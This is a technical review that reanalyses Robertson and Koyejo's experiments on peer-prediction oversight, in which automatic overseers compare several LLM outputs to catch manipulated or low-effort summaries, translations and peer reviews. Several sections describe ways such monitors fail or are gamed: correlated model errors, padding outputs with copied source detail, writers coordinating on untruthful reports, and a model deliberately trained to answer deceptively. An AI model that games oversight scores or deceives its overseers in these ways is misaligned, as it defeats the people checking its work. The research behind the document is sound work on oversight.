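When half the outputs are dishonest, the best overseer who counts shared facts errs 12% of the time at a compression ratio of 2:1, 37% at 10:1 and 41% at 20:1. Detection declines steadily, as the simplest hypothesis predicts. At 20:1, most honest pairs have no facts in common, so a lack of overlap is little evidence of dishonesty.

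A single altered fact is harder to catch by counting, but it can contradict a peer output that also mentions the vote. A peer that picks facts at random mentions any given fact with probability 10/n, the inverse of the compression ratio. One peer therefore has a 50% chance of exposing the 9 to 2 vote at 2:1 compression and a 5% chance at 20:1.

Using more peers can make up for high compression. With twenty honest peers at 20:1, any given fact has a 64% chance of appearing in at least one peer's output. If the overseer scores an output by counting how many of its ten facts appear in at least one peer's output, outputs with half their facts invented score about as far below honest ones as they do with a single peer at 2:1.

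#### When honest writers agree on what matters

The decline depends heavily on the assumption that writers choose facts at random. Suppose instead that honest writers always choose from the twenty most newsworthy facts, however long the article is, and that the dishonest writer takes five real facts from the same twenty. At every compression ratio from 2:1 upwards, two honest outputs then share five facts on average, and the dishonest writer falls short by 2.2 standard deviations. Detection now depends on the number of facts an honest writer might reasonably choose from rather than on compression, and that number grows with the length of the source only if people disagree about what is important.

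Real summaries presumably lie between these extremes. News writers put the main facts first, so two summaries of the bridge article would probably both include the vote, but two reviewers of a scientific paper may have very different complaints. Apart from the human references, nearly all the outputs in Robertson and Koyejo's data came from GPT-4o-mini under different prompts. Outputs from one model probably agree more on what is newsworthy than independent writers would, which makes peer comparison easier.

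Even with random choice, the ratio alone doesn't determine the result. The table keeps the output at ten facts and lengthens the source. If we instead fix the source at 200 facts and shorten the output, the shortfall is 7.1 standard deviations at 2:1, 0.78 at 10:1 and 0.37 at 20:1. At the same 2:1 ratio, an output of 100 facts is far easier to check than one of ten.

#### A yes-or-no question can produce a peak

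At 1.1:1, counting shared facts separates the two writers perfectly, because honest pairs share at least nine facts and the dishonest writer can share at most five. But a critic asked only whether the outputs have the same source should answer yes in both cases, because five shared facts are more than enough to establish a common source. The same-source test is saturated, meaning good and bad outputs both get the top score.

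If the critic answers yes whenever the outputs share at least one fact, the gap between the honest and dishonest writers' scores is the difference between the last two columns of the table. This gap is zero at 1.1:1 and under 2 points at 2:1, rises to about 26 points near 7.5:1, and falls to 18 points at 20:1. The yes-or-no question therefore works best at intermediate compression, even though the evidence for an overseer who counts shared facts steadily weakens as compression increases.

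This could also explain the peak that Robertson and Koyejo reported, which they attribute to variety among outputs. In the model, the peak comes from the wording of the question, and a stricter question would shift it. At 2:1, a critic that required four shared facts would accept 91% of honest outputs and 15% of half-invented ones. In their experiment, the critic's prompt offered three labels, "Significant Gain", "Little Gain" and "No Gain". A test with two outcomes has to group "Little Gain" with one of the other two labels, and that choice sets how strict the test is.

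### How much information a sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo also prove a limit on certification, which is more demanding than scoring. To certify an amount of information, a method must guarantee, with a stated confidence, that the true amount is at least that high, whatever the distribution of outputs. Their Theorem 3.3 applies to methods that see only how often pairs recur in a sample of N pairs. If a method claims confidence 1 − δ, then for any whole number k, it certifies no more than

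(1/M) f(M) + (1 − 1/M) f(0), where M = 2kN²,

with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k. The function f determines which kind of information is at stake. For Shannon's mutual information it is t ln t, and for total variation it is ½|t − 1|.

With N = 100 and k = 20, M is 400,000. The ceiling for Shannon information is ln 400,000 ≈ 12.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 18.6 bits. The ceiling for total variation is 1 − 1/400,000, which is very close to its maximum of 1.

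The proof compares the real distribution of pairs with an altered one that keeps the 200,000 most common pairs and replaces all the rarer ones with 200,000 equally likely pairs. In a sample of 100, the chance of drawing any of the rarer pairs twice is at most 2.5% under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats usually looks the same. But the altered distribution has only 400,000 possible pairs, so it can't contain more than ln 400,000 nats of information. A method that has to be right about both distributions can't certify more than that.

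The theorem extends a result by McAllester and Stratos, who found the ceiling of ln(2kN²) for Shannon information. Because the ceiling grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs, N, certifying large amounts of information is impractical. To certify 100 bits with k = 20, an overseer would need at least 10¹⁴ pairs.

The compression ratio doesn't appear in the theorem, so the ceiling is the same for translations and peer reviews. If anything, the ceiling matters more when compression is light, because two long translations of a document can share hundreds of bits, while two short reviews that share five bits are well below it. Robertson and Koyejo note that the theorem doesn't prescribe how results should scale with compression.

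The theorem also has limited relevance to the critic they used. The theorem assumes an overseer who sees only repeats and knows nothing about the distribution, whereas a language model processes the words themselves and has learned a great deal about how people write. McAllester and Stratos allow that methods with stronger assumptions may escape the limit. Their own log-probability estimator escapes it because it gives no guarantee.

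Because total variation can never exceed 1, it has almost no ceiling, but it also saturates. If two outputs name the same item out of M equally likely ones, they share log₂ M bits, and the distance between real and shuffled pairs is 1 − 1/M. That distance is 0.9 for ten items, 0.999 for a thousand, and 0.999999 for a million. Going from a thousand items to a million doubles the shared information from about ten bits to twenty but increases the distance by less than 0.001.

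### When agreement misleads

In the fact-selection model, no other writer invents the same facts as the dishonest one, but language models' errors are less independent. If two models both misread the vote as 9 to 2, their summaries agree, and an accurate third summary looks like the outlier. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement between two models can't show whether both are right or both are wrong in the same way. Measuring shared error usually requires the correct answers, which the overseer lacks.

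Models often share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between models' capabilities and the similarity of their mistakes, after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend on multiple-choice questions, and found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. An overseer should therefore compare outputs from different developers' models where possible, though those models may still make increasingly similar mistakes as they improve.

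Robertson proposes running one model repeatedly instead of using peers. The overseer takes an output and counts how many further runs on the same source it takes to get a match, then how many runs on fresh sources. If the same source gives a match on the first run and fresh sources only on the fourth, the score is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83. Averaged over many trials, the score equals the information, in nats, that the matched features carry about the source, which eliminates the loss from comparing two noisy copies. But a model that misreads the vote the same way every time would match itself perfectly.

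#### Padding and coordination

Writers can also agree on things that don't matter. In a model from *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), each person can either make an effort to observe an item's quality or, without effort, observe an irrelevant signal that is identical for everyone. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays by checking only the grammar. Their grades agree well and take little work, and a peer-prediction scheme may pay them more than it would for careful grading.

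The same trick works in the fact-selection model. Two writers who copy the first ten facts of a 200-fact source share all ten, while two honest writers share half a fact on average. Every copied fact is true and specific to the source, so the copyists score very well on the same-source test. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test writers who add as much source-specific detail as possible, useful or not.

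People learn to exploit such schemes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and could see their potential earnings. They soon coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, and people with no incentive to be truthful reported more honestly than they did. The workers had many rounds to learn, as a model does when it is trained with such a score as its reward.

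One remedy is to give no credit for information that is easy to find. A second version of Lu and colleagues' mechanism puts a synopsis of the item, such as a paper's abstract, in the prompt before the model predicts the peer's review. A review that only restates the abstract then barely improves the prediction. This suits peer review, because editors don't want reviews that repeat the abstract. It would work badly for news summaries, because an article's opening paragraph contains many of the facts that a good summary should repeat.

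#### Findings that only one writer makes

If only one reviewer spots a fatal error in a proof, and nothing in the other reviews relates to it, that reviewer gets no credit because the overseer can't tell a real error from an invented one. The problem grows with the number of things an honest reviewer might mention, since more true remarks then appear in only one review.

Robertson and Koyejo say their score measures "information shared with peers, not correctness", and add that minority views may not score lower. That can be true of a predictable minority. If one reviewer reliably praises what another attacks, each review helps predict the other. But this doesn't help a reviewer whose finding is unique, so a low score is better treated as a reason to check the source than as proof that the review is wrong.

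### Weak models as experts

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen test whether a weak model can compare outputs. They use the log-probability score. A small "expert" model predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's, and the second participant gets credit if its answer improves the prediction. The expert also sees both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers relate.

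The task was answering questions, with no long source to compress. The 37,079 questions covered 85 subjects, and answers were typically 300–1,000 words long, including the reasoning. Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter expert. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgments of answer quality.

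Small experts also did well at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The proposed explanation is that an expert that can't answer the question has to rely on the other participant's answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one hurts it more. But smaller experts didn't always do better. When honest and deceptive versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model competed, a 0.36-billion-parameter expert scored the honest one higher on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well with a 1.5-billion-parameter participant.

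Honest participants may also need to be in the majority. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

The scores were also a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, −0.04 for one with 3 billion and −0.16 for one with 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. When averaged by subject, the scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.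 Qiu and colleagues suspect that peer prediction resists deception better in scientific subjects because participants disagree less about which answers to expect in those subjects.

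## The ten-dataset experiment and its inverted-U result

Robertson and Koyejo measured how well several automatic overseers could separate good outputs from degraded ones in their ten datasets. They had publicly pre-registered a prediction of linear decline, but the results fitted an inverted U that peaked near a compression ratio of 10:1.

The published numbers can also be described more simply by task. The best overseer did very well on summaries, less well on translations and poorly on peer reviews. Once we know which of these three tasks a dataset belongs to, its compression ratio adds little to a prediction of the overseer's performance.

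### Writers, critics and judges

Two of the datasets are for German–English translation, one of standard test sentences (WMT14) and the other of literary prose (Opus Books). Seven are for summarization and cover chat dialogues (SamSum), medical texts (PubMed), groups of news articles (Multi-News), legislative bills (BillSum), single news articles (CNN/Daily Mail and XSum) and stories from Reddit (Reddit TIFU). The tenth consists of papers submitted to the conference ICLR in 2023. The analysis of output pairs used 100 ICLR papers and 186 to 268 sources from each of the other datasets.

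GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote nearly all the outputs. Each task had about thirty prompts, and each prompt counts as a separate writer. Faithful writers do the task accurately. Style writers are supposed to keep the content but change the presentation, for example with bureaucratic or theatrical language. Manipulative writers alter facts, reverse the emotional tone or push an agenda. Low-effort writers produce generic text, fill in a template or skim the source. Faithful and style writers form the good-faith group, and manipulative and low-effort writers form the degraded group.

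| Task | Faithful | Style | Manipulative | Low-effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 6 | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Summarization | 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Peer review | 4 | 12 | 8 | 5 |

The peer-review row includes the real human reviews as one faithful writer. For the other reviews, the model first took notes on the paper, following instructions that differed by writer. It then wrote each review from the notes alone, using the same template for every writer.

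Each task therefore has its own set of faults. Only 4 of 30 translators manipulate, compared with 10 of 29 summarizers, and manipulating a sentence differs from manipulating a review. Some difference is unavoidable, because dropping half the content is a clear failure in translation but may be good summarization. Still, a gap in detection between tasks could come from the prompts. The seven summarization datasets appear to share one set of prompts, so comparisons among them are the cleanest in the experiment.

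Even there, the boundary between good faith and low effort is unclear. A "minimalist" writer who produces extremely concise summaries counts as good faith, unlike the writer limited to fifteen words. The experiment varied the length of summaries of the same articles, but it can't show how length affects detection because the shortest summaries count as degraded by definition.

Three of the overseers are the peer comparisons from the previous section: the log-probability score, GPPM and the same-source test. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B supplied the log-probabilities, and GPT-4o-mini was the critic in the same-source test. A writer's overall score is the sum of its scores against every other writer on the same source. About half the peers in summarization are degraded, so this setting is harder than one with a single honest peer.

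GPT-4o-mini also acted as an LLM judge, picking the better of two outputs, once with the source and once without. The remaining method measures overlap with a human-written reference, using the standard metrics BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries.

In the main results, one model therefore wrote, compared and judged the texts. An appendix contradicts this by listing the larger GPT-4o as critic and judge for the summaries. This may be a mistake, but if it isn't, the summaries had a stronger overseer than the translations and reviews, and that alone would raise the middle of the curve.

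### Detection scores in the ten datasets

The table gives Cohen's d between good-faith and degraded outputs. Positive values mean the good-faith outputs scored higher, and the threshold for success is 0.5.

| Dataset | Listed ratio | Overlap with reference | Log-probability score | GPPM | Same-source test | Judge with source | Judge without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT14 | 1.1:1 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 3.32 | 2.53 | 0.24 |
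| Opus Books | 1.3:1 | 1.22 | 2.66 | 0.73 | 3.08 | 3.50 | −0.62 |
| SamSum | 4.8:1 | 0.11 | 2.52 | 2.52 | 6.14 | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| PubMed | 6.7:1 | 0.86 | 2.01 | 3.18 | 6.53 | 8.14 | 3.25 |
| Multi-News | 9.0:1 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 2.70 | 6.55 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| BillSum | 9.3:1 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 3.59 | 5.91 | 4.23 | 0.16 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 13.8:1 | 0.61 | 2.06 | 3.42 | 5.87 | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| Reddit TIFU | 16.1:1 | 0.13 | 2.52 | 3.76 | 7.23 | 2.70 | 0.05 |
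| XSum | 18.5:1 | 0.29 | 1.89 | 2.85 | 6.69 | 3.39 | −0.28 |
| ICLR 2023 | 20.2:1 | −0.12 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.26 | −1.69 |

All three peer comparisons pass the threshold in all ten datasets, and the same-source test always has the highest d. The same-source score roughly doubles between translation and summarization, stays high up to a compression ratio of 18.5:1, and then drops sharply at 20.2:1.

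The extremely large values of d exaggerate how easily an overseer could sort individual outputs. The study uses a paired d, which compares the two groups article by article. It presumably averages over about fifteen writers per group for each article, which removes most of the variation between individual summaries. A d of 7 would then mean that the good-faith average beats the degraded average on practically every article, though some individual degraded summaries may still beat good-faith ones.

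A separate analysis of individual pairs uses AUC to measure how often two faithful outputs score higher together than a faithful output paired with a degraded one. The same-source test has its highest d, 7.23, on Reddit TIFU, but the pairwise AUC there is 0.77, which corresponds to a d of only about 1.05 if scores are normally distributed. The next table shows the average published AUC for each task.

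| Method | Translation | Summarization | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability score | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| GPPM | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Same-source test | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The left half of the inverted U almost disappears when performance is measured by AUC instead of d. The same-source test scores only five points lower on translations than on summaries, and the other two methods score slightly higher on translations. The difference between the two measures is greatest for GPPM. Its d on translations is less than a quarter of its average d on summaries, but its AUC is higher on both translation datasets than on any of the seven summarization datasets.

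This may be partly because the AUC analysis leaves out the style writers. The calculation of d includes theatrical and futuristic translations as good faith, but a method that rewards similarity to other translations gives them lower scores, which pulls the good-faith average towards the degraded one. The failure on peer review remains under both measures. GPPM's AUC there is 0.42, which is below chance, so a pair with one faithful and one degraded review tended to score higher than a pair of faithful ones.

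### A curve through three clusters

Robertson and Koyejo support the inverted U by fitting a straight line and a quadratic curve to the scores. For the same-source test, they report that the quadratic accounts for 67% of the variation among the scores (R² = 0.67) and the line for 5% (R² = 0.05). The quadratic curve peaks near a compression ratio of 10:1.

Refitting the published scores gives 0.65 and 0.02, with the peak at about 11:1. The averages quoted in the paper for the log-probability score, GPPM and the same-source test (1.87, 2.70 and 5.20) also differ from the averages of the table's columns (1.97, 2.42 and 5.31). The fits and averages probably predate the final table. The discrepancies are small and don't change the shape of the curve.

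The quadratic curve should be compared with a model that ignores compression and predicts the average score for each task. Both have three adjustable numbers, which in the second model are one each for translation, summarization and peer review. The paper doesn't make this comparison. The values below come from recalculating all three fits from the table of d above.

| Method | R², straight line | R², quadratic | R², three task averages |
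|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source test | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| GPPM | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Log-probability score | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Judge with source | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Judge without source | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Task averages fit the scores better than the curve for all three peer comparisons, and by a wide margin for the same-source test. The curve fits the judges' scores somewhat better, but only because those scores are exceptionally high on PubMed. Without PubMed, task averages fit better there too, with an R² of 0.77 against the curve's 0.61 for the judge with the source, and 0.76 against 0.72 for the judge without it.

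There is only one peer-review dataset, so its "average" fits it perfectly, which gives the task averages an advantage in this comparison. Without that dataset, two task averages explain 92% of the variation in the same-source test across the remaining nine. A straight line explains 59% and slopes upwards, so detection improves with compression. A quadratic explains 81% and peaks near 14:1. It still curves back down because a low cluster followed by a high plateau looks like part of a parabola.

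The entire decline on the right of the inverted U comes from one dataset, the ICLR reviews. XSum is the closest match for comparison. The compression ratio rises by 9%, from 18.5:1 for XSum to 20.2:1 for the reviews, while the same-source score drops from 6.69 to 1.82. For compression to be the cause, its effect would have to change abruptly between those two ratios. Something about peer review is much more likely to be responsible, such as how differently two honest reviewers can write about the same paper.

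The peak near 10:1 also comes from the shape of the curve rather than from high scores at that ratio. The two datasets nearest to 10:1, Multi-News and BillSum, score 6.55 and 5.91 on the same-source test, and their average is below the summarization average of 6.42. Reddit TIFU scores highest, at 16.1:1, followed by XSum at 18.5:1. The curve peaks near the middle because the three datasets from other tasks pull down both ends.

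Across the seven summarization datasets, compression ratio and same-source score have a correlation of 0.44. The best-fit line rises by about 0.6 between 4.8:1 and 18.5:1, which is less than the reported margin of error on any of the seven scores. With so few points, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about a third of the time. These datasets give no good evidence of a trend and no evidence of a peak.

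This does not rule out an effect of compression. The three tasks do not overlap in compression ratio, with no translation above 1.3:1 and no peer review below 20:1, so comparing them makes it hard to separate the effect of compression from the effect of the task. Only summarization covers a range of ratios, and its seven scores have wide margins of error that could hide a modest trend.

The experiment also doesn't show what lowers the scores on translation. Saturation of yes-or-no questions in the fact-selection model could explain the low same-source scores, but GPPM doesn't use a yes-or-no question, and its d is also low on translations. The log-probability score doesn't drop on translations. It averages 2.14 there and 2.11 on summaries, and its best result of the ten is on Opus Books, which has a compression ratio of 1.3:1.

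The model also predicted that detection would weaken between compression ratios of about 7.5:1 and 20:1 if writers choose facts at random. The summaries show no such decline, perhaps because one language model wrote nearly all of them and chose similar facts however long the source was.

### The lengths behind the ratios

All these fits use the listed ratios, which describe the human-written references. But the overseers mostly judged summaries by GPT-4o-mini, which were often much longer. For the faithful summaries on CNN/Daily Mail, the true ratio was about 6:1 rather than the listed 13.8:1.

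Moving one point to the left might not matter much, but the correction probably differs between datasets. The CNN/Daily Mail configuration capped each summary at 150 tokens, or about 112 words, and the average faithful summary was close to that limit at 106 words. If the other datasets used the same prompts and cap, most faithful summaries of long sources would have been around 100 words, whatever the length of the reference. The listed ratio would then be too high for datasets with short references and too low for those with long ones.

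Robertson and Koyejo give detailed word counts for CNN/Daily Mail. For three of the other datasets, assuming typical reference lengths gives a rough idea of the correction:

| Dataset | Assumed reference length | Implied source length | Assumed length of a faithful summary | Listed ratio | Estimated true ratio | Same-source score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 20 words | 96 words | 50 words | 4.8:1 | 2:1 | 6.14 |
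| XSum | 23 words | 426 words | 106 words | 18.5:1 | 4:1 | 6.69 |
| Multi-News | 260 words | 2,340 words | 106 words | 9.0:1 | 22:1 | 6.55 |

These estimates rely on assumed lengths, and the Multi-News figure also assumes that the model read the whole source. But they show how unreliable the axis is. XSum, which has the highest listed ratio of the seven, would be among the least compressed, and Multi-News would move from the middle of the range to the far end.

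If the estimates are even roughly right, they further weaken the case for compression. These three datasets and CNN/Daily Mail all have same-source scores between 5.87 and 6.69, while their estimated true ratios range from 2:1 to 22:1. SamSum would be almost as lightly compressed as a translation but score about twice as high. Multi-News would have a higher compression ratio than the one listed for peer reviews but score more than three times as high.

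Assigning each dataset a single compression ratio also averages over outputs whose ratios can differ more than those assigned to most of the datasets. For example, summaries of the same CNN/Daily Mail articles have ratios of 6:1 and 41:1.

The paper reports that scores correlate only weakly with output length (below 0.4 in either direction). This rules out the simplest artifact, in which longer summaries score higher merely because they have more words to share. Length could still explain up to 16% of the variation in scores, and the test doesn't show how compression would affect the detection of bad summaries if honest writers had to be brief.

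### Judges with and without the source

The judge given the source passed the threshold in nine of ten datasets, failing only on peer review. Its average d was 3.5, compared with 5.3 for the same-source test, though it scored higher than that test on Opus Books and PubMed. Its scores give little support to the inverted U. Excluding PubMed, its summarization scores average 3.4 and its translation scores 3.0, a small difference given that the individual translation scores differ by about one point.

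Without the source, the same judge's average d fell to 0.3, and its score dropped in every dataset. Some drop is to be expected, because an overseer who loses the source loses evidence. But a judge with no useful evidence at all should score about zero. In three datasets it scored below zero, which means that it preferred the degraded outputs:

- On Opus Books (1.3:1), d fell from 3.50 with the source to −0.62 without it.
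- On XSum (18.5:1), it fell from 3.39 to −0.28.
- On the ICLR reviews (20.2:1), it fell from 0.26 to −1.69.

These inversions don't follow the compression ratio. They occur at both ends of the range, while WMT14 (1.1:1) has a slightly positive score and Reddit TIFU (16.1:1) has a score close to zero.

A more likely cause is that a judge without the source rewards good writing. For reviews, its instructions mention clarity, coherence, depth and informativeness, but it has no way to check accuracy. Such a judge could reasonably give low scores to many good-faith writers, whose outputs include poetic summaries, jargon-filled reviews and translations in the style of the year 2200, while a summary with altered numbers can still be clear and detailed. If so, the inversions come partly from counting style writers as good faith. Scoring the judge only on faithful and degraded outputs would test this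 explanation.

The paper's text counts six of ten datasets as successes for the judge without the source. Only four have a d above 0.5: SamSum, PubMed, Multi-News and CNN/Daily Mail. Reaching six requires ignoring the minus signs and counting Opus Books and ICLR, where the judge strongly preferred the degraded outputs, as successes.

The scoring rule in the AUC analysis works against judges because it scores each pair in both directions and takes the average. If a judge correctly prefers a faithful summary to a doctored one, the faithful summary gets a point and the doctored one gets none, so the pair averages half a point. Two equally good summaries also average half a point, whichever one the judge prefers. Even a perfect judge could therefore get an AUC of 0.5, so the values between 0.49 and 0.68 for a judge with the source don't establish that it is close to useless.

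Peer comparisons don't have this problem, because shared information is a property of the pair. Cohen's d, which counts each writer separately, is the fairer measure for judges. By that measure, a judge with the source oversees translations and summaries well. Robertson and Koyejo found that the same-source test kept most of its accuracy under simple surface changes to the text.

The strongest evidence is the comparison between the judge without the source and the same-source test. Both used the same kind of model to examine pairs of outputs without seeing the source. Asking which output was better gave an average d of 0.3, while asking whether the two came from the same source gave 5.3. This difference doesn't depend on the compression ratio or the shape of any curve, but it does depend on having several outputs from each source, including enough honest ones, and on degraded writers not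 trying to share as much detail as possible with their peers.

### From the abstract to an appendix

The inverted U became less prominent as the paper developed. The first version mentioned it in the abstract. An earlier text also gave it a paragraph in the results and its own heading in the discussion. That discussion linked the best range of ratios to about three "effective dimensions" of variation among the outputs, a measure that a later section examines. The final version omits the inverted U from the abstract, the list of main results and the conclusions, and the curve fits are in an appendix.

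The finding that detection works best near 10:1 is therefore no longer one of the paper's main claims, although readers of the first abstract could easily think it is. The final version still attributes the failure on peer review to compression, saying that detection becomes "inherently limited" when a task discards most of the information. The XSum result is hard to reconcile with that explanation if the listed ratios are right, and if they are wrong, the experiment has no reliable measure of compression with which to show an effect.

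No replication with 2026 models seems to have appeared. The closest work is a follow-up by Robertson, *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, which covers PubMed, Opus Books and the ICLR reviews with the same numbers of sources and again uses GPT-4o-mini as the critic. It is useful here because it averages each writer's scores over all sources before testing whether faithful writers outrank degraded ones.

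With only a third of the possible comparisons, the AUC for ranking writers was 0.967 on PubMed, 0.938 on Opus Books and 0.646 on the reviews. The PubMed figure means that 58 of the 60 pairings of a faithful and a degraded writer were ranked correctly. So an overseer who sees nearly 200 outputs from each writer can identify bad translators almost as well as bad summarizers, even though the compression ratio is 1.3:1 for translation and 6.7:1 for summarization. Peer review remains difficult even after averaging over 100 papers. The follow-up attributes the variation to how distinguishable the writers are in each dataset, and doesn't invoke compression.

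It also replaced the critic with Llama3-70b, and the new ranking of writers had a correlation of 0.872 with the original. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend heavily on the choice of critic, but the check doesn't show whether newer or more varied writers would give the same pattern across tasks.

*PromptNCE* (2026) estimates shared information from probabilities that a language model states when prompted, without needing access to the model's token probabilities. A stated probability can vary by degrees, so it might avoid some of the saturation of a yes-or-no answer.

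Newer models could change the results in either direction. A stronger writer can hide an altered fact better, but a stronger critic can also notice more contradictions. If the critic is asked only whether two texts have the same source, though, a stronger one might be worse at separating good translations from bad ones, because it would more reliably recognize that a doctored translation and an honest one come from the same sentence.

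## Translation and other tasks with few acceptable outputs

Robertson and Koyejo attribute the low same-source scores on translation to how little freedom a sentence leaves its translator, which makes good and bad translations nearly alike. A task is near-deterministic when its source allows few acceptable outputs. This is different from having a low compression ratio. Translating a sentence keeps nearly all the information in the source and adding up a column of figures keeps almost none, yet both tasks have few acceptable outputs.

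Entropy measures how much choice remains. If p(y|x) is the probability that a competent writer who is given source x produces output y, the entropy is

H(Y | X = x) = −Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

A sentence with eight equally common translations has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that everyone translates identically has zero. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts the entropy of a language model's output into a branching factor, the effective number of options the model has at each token. With a branching factor of B, a text of N tokens has B^N effective versions. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 1.2 gives about 38 versions, and a factor of 2 gives about a million.

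Most of these versions may differ only in wording. "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the bridge" and "By seven votes to four, councillors decided to shut the bridge" are different texts with one meaning. Since a text determines its meaning M, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y | x) = H(M | x) + H(Y | M, x).

Suppose a sentence has sixteen equally common translations that all mean the same thing. The choice among them has 4 bits of entropy, all from wording. A three-bullet summary might also have 4 bits, from four equally common selections of facts with four equally common wordings each. Comparing outputs helps an overseer much more with the translations. If the source reports the result of a vote, a translation that changes the result contradicts every honest translation, while a summary that changes it contradicts only the honest summaries that mention the vote.

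### How much acceptable outputs vary

Whether translation counts as near-deterministic depends on which part of the entropy a study measures. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) measured how much wording varies between people. They took sentences that several people had independently translated or corrected for grammar, counted the edits needed to turn one person's version into another's, and divided by the average length. English-to-German translations varied significantly more than grammatical corrections, regardless of sentence length.

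The models that Stahlberg and Kulikov's team trained showed the same contrast. The grammar model gave its most probable correction 40% of the probability on average. For translation, even a list of 1,000 candidates covered half the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences, so by this measure translation is more uncertain than grammar correction.

In *What Comes Next?* (2023), Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues compared translation with more open-ended tasks. They took random pairs of human outputs for the same input and measured how much each pair differed in vocabulary, grammar and meaning, using embeddings to compare meaning. Translation and text simplification varied little, and replies in a conversation varied most. Stories written from the same prompt shared much of their grammar but differed widely in content. Giulianelli and colleagues think translations vary little because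 the task fixes what the writer has to communicate "almost unequivocally".

The two studies agree once wording and meaning are separated, because translation has many acceptable wordings but few acceptable meanings. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It counts two responses as different only if a user would find the difference meaningful for the task. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but should reach the same answer.

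Variety also depends on the writer. The translation model that Giulianelli's team tested varied less than human translators did, while models for stories and dialogue varied more than people. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that one kind of training after the initial stage cut the diversity of a model's outputs by 62%, measured with sentence embeddings. Outputs from a single trained model may therefore be a poor guide to how much independent writers would differ.

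The same paper reports the average diversity of 13 models on 15 tasks. Translation is not among them, but two of the datasets in the ten-dataset experiment are:

| Task | Average length | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 137 words | 0.128 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 120 words | 0.157 |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 142 words | 0.262 |
| XSum summaries | 158 words | 0.292 |
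| Stories from a prompt (WritingPrompts) | 704 words | 0.397 |

Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles were nearly as uniform as solutions to mathematics problems, while XSum summaries, also of single news articles, were almost twice as diverse. Robertson and Koyejo's scores for the same-source test on these two datasets were 5.87 and 6.69, with overlapping margins of error. The scores should differ clearly if variety among outputs determines how well the test works.

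### Why d and AUC disagree about translation

The two statistics are least consistent for GPPM, the log-probability score without its baseline. Its d is only about 0.7 on both the WMT14 news sentences and the Opus Books literary sentences, but its AUCs on them, 0.70 and 0.74 respectively, are its highest in the experiment.

Part of the reason is that d includes the style writers and the AUC leaves them out. They make up 71% of both the good-faith translators (15 of 21) and the summarizers (10 of 14), so their share can't explain why GPPM's d is low on translations and high on summaries. The style prompts must do more damage to a translated sentence than to a summary. This is plausible, because rewriting one sentence as poetry or in the language of the year 2200 can replace nearly every word, while a poetic summary of an article may keep its names and places.

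GPPM has a particular problem with such texts. For the AUC, Robertson and Koyejo average each pair's score over both directions. Ignoring any adjustment for length, GPPM's average equals the log-probability score minus half the bits needed to encode the two texts separately, so it penalizes long or unusual writing.

Suppose a plain translation takes 60 bits to encode, and two plain, honest translations share 40 of those bits. A doctored translation in equally plain language also takes 60 bits but shares only 30 with an honest one. A poetic translation takes 120 bits and also shares 30.

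| Compared with a plain, honest translation | Log-probability score | GPPM |
|---|---|---|
| Another plain, honest translation | 40 | −20 |
| A doctored translation in plain language | 30 | −30 |
| A poetic translation | 30 | −60 |

Both methods rank the plain, honest translation above the doctored one, so both do well on AUC, which excludes the poem. But the calculation of d counts the poem as good faith, and GPPM ranks it far below the doctored translation. The experiment capped summaries at 150 tokens but set no limit on translations, so elaborate translations could accumulate a larger penalty. Sarcastic and exaggerated translations, which count as degraded, would also take more bits, raising GPPM's AUC further. Recalculating d without the style writers would show how much of the gap they explain.

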